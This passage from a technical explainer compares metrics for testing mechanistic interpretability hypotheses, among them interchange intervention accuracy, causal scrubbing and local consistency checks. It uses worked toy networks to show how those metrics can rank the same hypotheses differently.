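| Both fail | 100 | 10 |

If the hypotheses were equally good, each would be equally likely to pass a swap that only one of them passes. In case 1, A passes all 20 of these swaps, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. In case 2, A passes 110 of 200, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The totals are the same, but only case 1 is good evidence that A is better.

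Asiaee compared affine replacement with random pruning on the same draws, keeping 256 units and setting p to 0.5. The estimated difference was 3.3 points. Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of error of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been zero. The betting method gave a margin of 1.6 points, which ruled out zero.

Geng and colleagues also used shared draws when they compared circuits. For each of 100 prompts, every circuit received replacement activations from the same three other prompts. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the prompts and kept the results for each pair of circuits together.

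### Uncertainty about the hypothesis itself

The intervals so far apply to a hypothesis that researchers chose before the test. If they try 50 alignments and report the best, its score is probably too high, because the highest score tends to be partly due to chance in the sample. A simple correction divides the permitted chance of error by 50. With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating every score to within 2 points then takes 9,502 swaps instead of 4,612. Researchers can also choose the alignment on one sample and measure its score on a new one.

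The data can also change which hypothesis researchers find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this with automatic circuit searches in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by randomly sampling examples from the original with replacement, then reran the whole search on each.

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When they resampled the examples, the average overlap was only 0.56, which means two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Resampling may reduce the overlap more because it leaves out about a third of the original examples and repeats others.

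Part of the instability comes from the network. In GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of replacing each connection's activation and found that its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With a fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Search settings also contribute to the instability. On one task, a circuit found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

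Méloux and colleagues also varied the intervention by adding different amounts of random noise to the input. The important components changed with the amount of noise. They interpret this as a change in the question being asked, since different parts of the network may respond to small and large disturbances. They recommend varying the intervention and reporting how much circuits overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8.

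*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, supports such checks with an optional reliability score that combines the size of an intervention's effect with its consistency across repeated searches. The score is optional because it requires running the search again. *CircuitKIT* leaves large-scale measurements to future work.

Unstable circuits don't prove that several explanations are equally good, since some of the variation may come from small samples or poor approximations. A stable explanation may still be wrong. Asiaee acknowledges a similar limit for confidence intervals, which can show how precise a score is but not whether it measures the right thing. For example, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent IIA on networks with random weights, and more swaps from the same population would only have narrowed the interval around that score.

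## Why the metrics rank the same hypotheses differently

The ranking of two hypotheses can reverse when researchers change the baseline or the number of units they swap. Changing the metric can also reverse it, even when the network, data and hypotheses stay the same.

### Two hypotheses about one network

The offset-sum network from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with small numbers. Let the input be three digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a last number, x₄, which is 1 or −1. All values are equally common. The network outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 2, and the correct answer is the sum without the 2. The loss is the absolute error, so the network's loss is 2. Shuffling the labels raises it to 6.0.

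Consider two false hypotheses:

- **Hypothesis A** ignores x₄. It predicts the output x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2, and its alignment correctly identifies a unit that holds x₁ + x₂ + x₃.
- **Hypothesis B** has the right formula but reads a first digit of 9 as 0. Its alignment correctly identifies a unit that holds x₁.

To calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for A, we copy the unit that holds the sum of the three digits from a source run into a base run. The network adds the base's x₄ to the copied sum and A doesn't, so their outputs always differ by 1 and A scores 0 per cent. For B, we copy the unit that holds x₁. The outputs match unless the source's first digit is 9, so B scores 90 per cent.

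The same swaps give the distances. A's error is always 1, so its mean and maximum are both 1. B is wrong by 9 in a tenth of cases and otherwise exact, so its mean error is 0.9 and its maximum is 9.

Causal scrubbing under A keeps the sum of the digits and replaces x₄ at random. This leaves the average loss at 2, as in the earlier calculation, so A recovers 100 per cent.

Under B, first digits of 0 and 9 count as equivalent, so scrubbing can exchange them. If it keeps the other three numbers, the results are:

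| Original first digit | Replacement | Share of runs | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | The same digit | 80% | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | 5% | 11 |
| 9 | 0 | 5% | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5% | 2 |

The average error is 2.7, so B recovers (6 − 2.7)/(6 − 2), or 82.5 per cent. If scrubbing could also swap whole inputs for which B predicts the same output, B would recover only about 70 per cent, while A would still recover 100.

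The last measure is the mean absolute change in loss. Under A, half the replacements change the loss by 2, so the mean is 1.0. Under B, one replacement in twenty changes it by 9 and another one in twenty changes it by 5, so the mean is 0.7.

| Metric | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0% | 90% | B |
| Fraction of loss recovered | 100% | 82.5% | A |
| Mean output distance | 1 | 0.9 | B |
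| Worst output distance | 1 | 9 | A |
| Mean absolute change in loss | 1.0 | 0.7 | B |

### What causes each reversal

IIA and the worst-case distance rank A and B differently because A is always slightly wrong and B is occasionally very wrong. IIA depends only on how often errors occur, while the worst-case distance depends only on the size of the largest error. If researchers counted any output within 1 of the prediction as a match, A's accuracy would rise from 0 to 100 per cent and B's would stay at 90.

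The mean distance depends on both how often errors occur and how large they are, and here it is only 0.1 lower for B than for A. If x₄ were 0.8 or −0.8 instead of 1 or −1, A's mean error would be 0.8 and A would rank first. The mean and worst-case distances give different rankings only because they summarise the same errors in different ways.

A gets a perfect score for loss recovered because replacing x₄ lowers the loss as often as it raises it, and by the same amount, so the changes cancel. B's errors are so large that they raise the loss in both directions. Replacing a 0 with a 9 makes the answer 11 too high, and replacing a 9 with a 0 makes it 7 too low. Taking absolute changes removes A's advantage, and so does correcting the network. If the network didn't add 2, scrubbing would raise the loss from 0 to 1 under A and to 0.9 under B, so B would come first on this metric too.

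Apart from cancellation, IIA and the fraction of loss recovered also disagree because IIA depends on the output A predicts, while scrubbing never uses it. Suppose we change A's prediction to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 3, which is exactly right when x₄ is 1 and wrong by 2 when x₄ is −1. IIA rises from 0 to 50 per cent, the worst distance doubles to 2, and the mean distance stays at 1. The fraction of loss recovered is still 100 per cent, and would be even if A predicted an output a thousand times too large.

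Even two scores called IIA can rank hypotheses differently. Geiger and colleagues average over individual interventions, whereas *Bucketing the Good Apples* counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the high-level model. Suppose one hypothesis has a single variable, and swapping it works on 85 per cent of pairs. Another has two variables whose swaps each work on 90 per cent of pairs but fail on different ones. The second hypothesis ranks higher if we average over its variables (90 per cent) but lower if both swaps must work (80 per cent).

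### Structural differences between the tests

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev's 2023 comparison of the methods traces many of their disagreements to the way each test is built.

Causal scrubbing compares the network only with itself, so the network's output can be a continuous loss even if the hypothesis uses only true and false values. But scrubbing makes only replacements that should change nothing if the hypothesis is true, so it doesn't test predictions about change. Suppose a network outputs x and the hypothesis predicts −x. Scrubbing can only replace an input with an equal one, so the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention detects the error, because when it copies 5 into the network, the hypothesis predicts −5 but the network outputs 5.

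A commenter on the comparison argued that this restriction isn't fundamental to causal scrubbing, and that nobody had yet written up an extension that also makes changes with a predicted effect.

Scrubbing is more demanding in another respect, because it gives each path through the network its own copy of the input. Here is an invented example using the four-node network in which this lets three inputs affect the output instead of two. The input is 0, 1 or 2, and the nodes work as follows:

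- Node B copies the input.
- Node C raises a flag if it receives 0 directly from the input and 1 from B.
- Node D outputs 0 if the flag is up and B sends it a 2. Otherwise it outputs 1.

The false hypothesis is that B, C and D are each constant and the output is always 1. The flag is never up on ordinary inputs. An interchange intervention can raise it by running the network on 0 and copying B from a run on 1, but D then receives the same 1 from B and outputs 1. Copying C from an ordinary run can't raise the flag. The hypothesis therefore passes every interchange intervention, even those that replace several nodes at once. In the tree version, C can receive 0 and 1 while a separate copy of B sends D a 2. If the inputs are equally common, this happens in one run out of 27, and the output is then 0 instead of 1.

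Nested interchange interventions can produce the same combination. Geiger and colleagues define a recursive interchange intervention, which copies a value from a run that itself contains an intervention. We could first raise the flag as above, then copy the raised flag into a run on the input 2, and the network would output 0. Geiger and colleagues use this operation to describe causal scrubbing, so researchers could also choose to split the network into paths when they measure IIA.

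The commenter preferred to say that the tree makes hypotheses more expressive, rather than that it makes the test stricter. With separate paths, a hypothesis can claim that an attention head matters only to one later head.

### Hypotheses that one test accepts and another rejects

Scrubbing always accepts the hypothesis that passes the whole input from node to node. The other methods reject it because its output is the whole input, which doesn't match the network's output.

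Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can also both accept a hypothesis that includes an imaginary circuit, if that circuit has no effect on the output. As an extreme example, suppose a network's output is always the same, and we hypothesize that one of its units checks whether the input is a prime number. No replacement can change the output, so both tests accept the hypothesis even if the unit doesn't do this. Comparing the intermediate values would expose the error. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler hypotheses might also exclude such circuits, but they don't know whether it would exclude all of them.

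Their most elaborate example concerns swapping one node at a time. A network has five copies of a test for whether a number is between 5 and 10, and outputs True if at least three of them return True. Under the false hypothesis, two copies check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both. The hypothesised output is True if at least four of the five checks succeed.

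The network and the hypothesis agree on every ordinary input. They also agree after any swap of a single node, because the four remaining nodes determine the answer in both models. Swapping two nodes exposes the mistake. If we run both models on 7 but replace the two "at least 5" nodes with their values on 1, three copies in the network still give True, so it outputs True. In the hypothesis, only three checks succeed, so it predicts False.

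Scrubbing also rejects the hypothesis. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and the original input is 7. The "at least 5" nodes can run on 7 or 18, and the "at most 10" nodes on 1 or 7. In the network, each of these four copies therefore gives True half the time, and the fifth always does. At least three copies give True in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations, so the network's answer is wrong in the other 5.

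Early interchange interventions could change only one variable at a time, so they would have accepted this hypothesis. Later versions can change several at once, and they reject it.

### Checking one step at a time

All the tests so far look at the output, which may be many steps away from the intervention. Locally consistent abstractions check each step separately. For every variable X in the high-level model, the requirement is

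f_X(τ(parents)) = τ(g_X(parents))

Here g_X is the network's rule for computing the part aligned with X, f_X is the hypothesis's rule for computing X, and "parents" are the activations that feed into that part of the network. Running the network for one step and then translating the result should give the same value as translating the parents first and then applying the hypothesis's rule. The translation τ can be learned for the internal variables but must leave the output unchanged. Otherwise, τ could map every output to the same value, and the hypothesis would have nothing to explain.

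The idea comes from *Research agenda*, which describes any computation as a memory state that changes step by step. An abstraction discards some of the information in the state, and a good one keeps enough to predict its own next state. Keeping the whole state and keeping nothing both meet this condition, but neither is useful. *Research agenda* therefore adds that an abstraction should be as small as possible and should help to predict the parts of the output that matter. It doesn't specify how to measure either property. It also notes that one step in the abstraction may correspond to several in the original computation, which the basic condition doesn't allow.

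A local check rejects the imaginary prime-number circuit if the unit's activations don't distinguish primes from other numbers, because no translation can then recover the claimed value. But it accepts some hypotheses that the other tests reject. Suppose a network computes the same number twice and outputs the average of the two copies, and a hypothesis includes only the first copy. In an ordinary run the copies are equal, so the average equals the first copy and the hypothesis passes the local check. It fails under an interchange intervention. If the number is 4 on the base input and 10 on the source, copying the first unit from the source run makes the network output 7, while the hypothesis predicts 10. Scrubbing also rejects the hypothesis, because it replaces the second copy at random.

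The result of a local check can depend on how researchers sample the activations. If they took the two copies from different inputs, the average would no longer equal the first copy and the check would fail. Even separate sampling doesn't expose the network with the flag. The check on node C may raise the flag, but the check on D takes C's activation from an ordinary run, where the flag is down, so strange values produced by one step never enter the next.

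This also prevents errors from accumulating. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, a network simulates a double pendulum, which is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the hypothesis describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the total local error is small, but after enough steps the predicted position is completely wrong. As a simpler example, suppose each step doubles any earlier error and adds an error of 0.001. After 20 steps, the local errors add up to 0.02, while the error in the output is about 1,049.

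For A and B, the local errors happen to equal the output distances. A calculates the sum of the three digits correctly and then makes an error of 1 in the final step. B makes an error of 9 on a tenth of inputs, either when it reads the digit or when it adds it, depending on the translation. The average errors are again 1 for A and 0.9 for B. The rankings would differ only in a longer computation, where a small early error could grow in later steps.

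### Whether the methods have an order of strictness

Jenner and colleagues conclude that an exact causal abstraction also passes the local checks and the interchange interventions. For any other pair of methods, they conclude that each probably accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. They aren't certain because they hadn't written down examples for every pair.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalizes one of these implications by showing that passing every interchange intervention is equivalent to being an exact abstraction over the internal states that researchers can assemble from runs on inputs. A hypothesis that is an exact abstraction over all states therefore passes, but passing doesn't guarantee an exact abstraction over all states.

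Bereska and Gavves give a simpler picture in their 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability. They describe a hierarchy with full causal abstraction as the strictest method, locally consistent abstractions in the middle and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The examples don't support this order:

| False hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
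| Predicts −x when the network outputs x | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Passes the whole input along | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Adds an imaginary circuit with no effect on the output | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Gives five identical copies different jobs | Accept if only one node changes at a time | Reject | Reject |
| Ignores the flag | Accept unless researchers nest them | Reject | Accept |
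| Mentions one of two duplicate units | Reject | Reject | Accept if all values come from one run |

Neither local checks nor causal scrubbing is stricter than the other. Local checks accept the duplicate-units and flag hypotheses even though scrubbing rejects them. They also reject the first three hypotheses in the table, all of which pass scrubbing. The review is right that full causal abstraction is stricter than local checks, but the rest of its hierarchy is wrong.

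The examples show that the methods can disagree, but not how often they do. Jenner and colleagues expect the methods to give similar results in many practical cases. They also doubt that researchers should always use the strictest test or accept only hypotheses that pass every test, since stricter tests may require hypotheses to describe more of the network, making those hypotheses harder to find or understand.

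### The same outputs by different steps

Some false hypotheses score perfectly on both IIA and causal scrubbing because they describe a different computation that gives the same answers. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a program that compares two positive numbers by comparing their reciprocals. The false hypothesis is that it compares the numbers directly. With digits from 1 to 9 and 10,000 resamples, the scrubbed loss was 0 for both the true and the false hypothesis, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

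Scrubbing distinguished most of the 24 orders for adding four digits, although every order gives the same total, because the intermediate steps hold different information. For example, the sum of the first two digits doesn't reveal the sum of the first and third. But a number and its reciprocal carry the same information. The hypotheses that a unit holds x₀ and that it holds 1/x₀ therefore sort inputs into the same groups and permit the same replacements, so scrubbing can't distinguish them however many samples researchers draw. Interchange interventions can't either, because copying a unit's value from another run transfers both the number and its reciprocal.

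For some purposes the two accounts are equally good. Someone who says that a network sorts a list may not care which sorting algorithm it uses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that the equivalence holds only for the tested inputs, and that the difference could matter on other inputs. For example, a program that finds the larger of two numbers by picking the one with the smaller reciprocal is right for any two positive numbers but wrong for −2 and 3, because −1/2 is less than 1/3.

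Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose to check the intermediate values directly. They split the network and the hypothesis into matching steps and use translations in both directions: α turns activations into values in the hypothesis, and γ turns those values back into activations. Four axioms then specify how often the two must agree:

| Axiom | What researchers run | What should stay the same |
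|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The hypothesis from the input up to step i | The value that α reads from the network at step i |
| Component equivalence | Step i of the hypothesis, starting from values that α reads from the network | The value that α reads from the network at step i |
| Prefix replaceability | The hypothesis up to step i, then the rest of the network | The network's final answer |
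| Component replaceability | The network, with step i done by the hypothesis | The network's final answer |

For example, prefix equivalence requires that, at every step i,

Pr[ α(network's activations after step i) = hypothesis's value after step i ] ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted error rate. Researchers can estimate it by counting failures on a test set, without needing the correct answers.

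Errors can add up across steps, so checking each step alone isn't enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to 50 per cent. With twenty steps, it could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require agreement for whole prefixes as well as for single steps.

The axioms can separate the two ways of comparing numbers if α and γ must be linear. A straight line crosses the curve 1/x at most twice for positive x, so a linear α can recover the correct digit from its reciprocal for at most two of the nine digits. If α can be any function, it can calculate the reciprocal and the false hypothesis passes. The result therefore depends on restricting α and γ, an issue that also caused difficulties for IIA, where unrestricted alignments could fit any algorithm that solves the task. Palumbo and colleagues argue that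 an analyst who wants the complexity in the hypothesis rather than the translation would still prefer the true account, but the axioms don't measure this preference.

### A reversal in a trained network

Palumbo and colleagues also found a case in which two hypotheses about a trained transformer swapped ranks. The transformer reads a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables, and decides with 99.76 per cent accuracy whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes the formula true. In their account, the first of its two layers reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second respond to different sets of assignments that satisfy the formula. Strong activity in any one of these neurons is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

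They described these neurons in two ways. The simpler hypothesis gives each neuron a list of assignments and says that it is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more complex one uses decision trees, which can also represent neurons whose activity falls when a certain assignment works. These are upper estimates of the error rates, each the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval:

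| What researchers compare | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer after replacing both steps with the hypothesis | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The decision trees are much better at predicting which neurons are active, but the simple lists preserve the final answer more often. This can happen because the last step needs only one active neuron to classify a formula as satisfiable. A hypothesis can be wrong about which neurons are active and still give the right answer, as long as it predicts at least one active neuron for satisfiable formulas and none for the others. The decision trees are therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know what each neuron does, even though comparing only outputs would favor the simple lists.

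The method of translating predictions back into activations also affects the scores. When the hypothesis predicted an active neuron, the researchers set its activation to 2, well above their 0.5 threshold for counting a neuron as active. Without this amplification, both hypotheses score much worse, although the simple lists still do better. The replacements changed 13.5 per cent of answers under the simple lists and 24.9 per cent under the decision trees.

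The result also depends on which values count as the same. For the first layer, the hypothesis matched every clause in the test set when researchers ignored the order of the two terms in a clause, but the error rate was about 85 per cent when the order had to match. Palumbo and colleagues ignore the order because it doesn't change the clause's meaning and has little effect on the second layer.

They also applied the axioms to a published explanation, based on sines and cosines, of a second network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if those values had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step never matched. Treating values with the same effects as equal ignores harmless variation, but it also makes the test of internal values more like a test of outputs.

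The axioms have a weakness in networks with duplicate parts. If two units carry the same information and the hypothesis is wrong about both, replacing one may have no effect because the other compensates. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom for replacing several parts at once, but say researchers can't yet check it efficiently. They describe the four main axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

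### Choosing a metric for a claim

The most useful metric for a claim is the one that would give a bad score if the claim were false. Mueller and colleagues describe IIA as the degree to which a hypothesis faithfully abstracts a language model. That description fits claims about exact answers after swaps, but not claims about the size of errors or the intermediate steps. For example, Hypothesis A has an IIA of 0 even though its predictions are always within 1 of the network's output.

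| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Changing this variable inside the network changes the answer as the algorithm predicts | IIA, reported separately for swaps that should change the answer |
| Nothing outside the hypothesis matters to average performance | Fraction of loss recovered under causal scrubbing |
| Nothing outside the hypothesis matters to individual answers | Distance between the scrubbed and original outputs, input by input |
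| The hypothesis predicts the output to within α | Worst-case distance, with a proof or a check of every case |
| The hypothesis is usually close | Mean distance, with the share of large errors |
| The network goes through these intermediate steps | Prefix and component equivalence, with a restricted translation |
| A program can replace part of the network | Replaceability of that part, measured on the final answer |

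Some claims are weaker and need simpler tests. To learn whether a network uses a concept, researchers can remove the concept and see whether performance falls. Geiger and colleagues note that this doesn't show how the network uses it. To test whether a set of units carries the whole effect of changing an input, researchers can compare the total effect, which is the resulting change in output, with the indirect effect, which is the part of that change that passes through those units. If the units carry the whole effect, the two are equal.

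A claim also has to specify which interventions it covers, and some interventions may have no clear meaning. For example, Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. The choice of interventions also affects what the claim must include. A researcher who only wants to predict the network's answers on ordinary inputs may not need to include a duplicate circuit, but one who plans to edit activations does, because the duplicate could undo part of the edit.

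Jenner and colleagues raise a related problem with one proposal for detecting anomalies, which is to learn an explanation of a network's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when the explanation fails on a new input. A test that is too strict could force the explanation to include an unusual mechanism in advance, and the alarm would then not go off when that mechanism became active.

For the network in the first example, someone who needs a rough substitute for its output should choose A, which is always within 1 of that output. Someone who wants to change the first digit inside the network and predict the exact result should choose B, provided the new digit isn't 9. Someone who wants to know whether the network uses x₄ should reject A despite its perfect score for loss recovered, because replacing x₄ changes the output by 2 in half of the runs.
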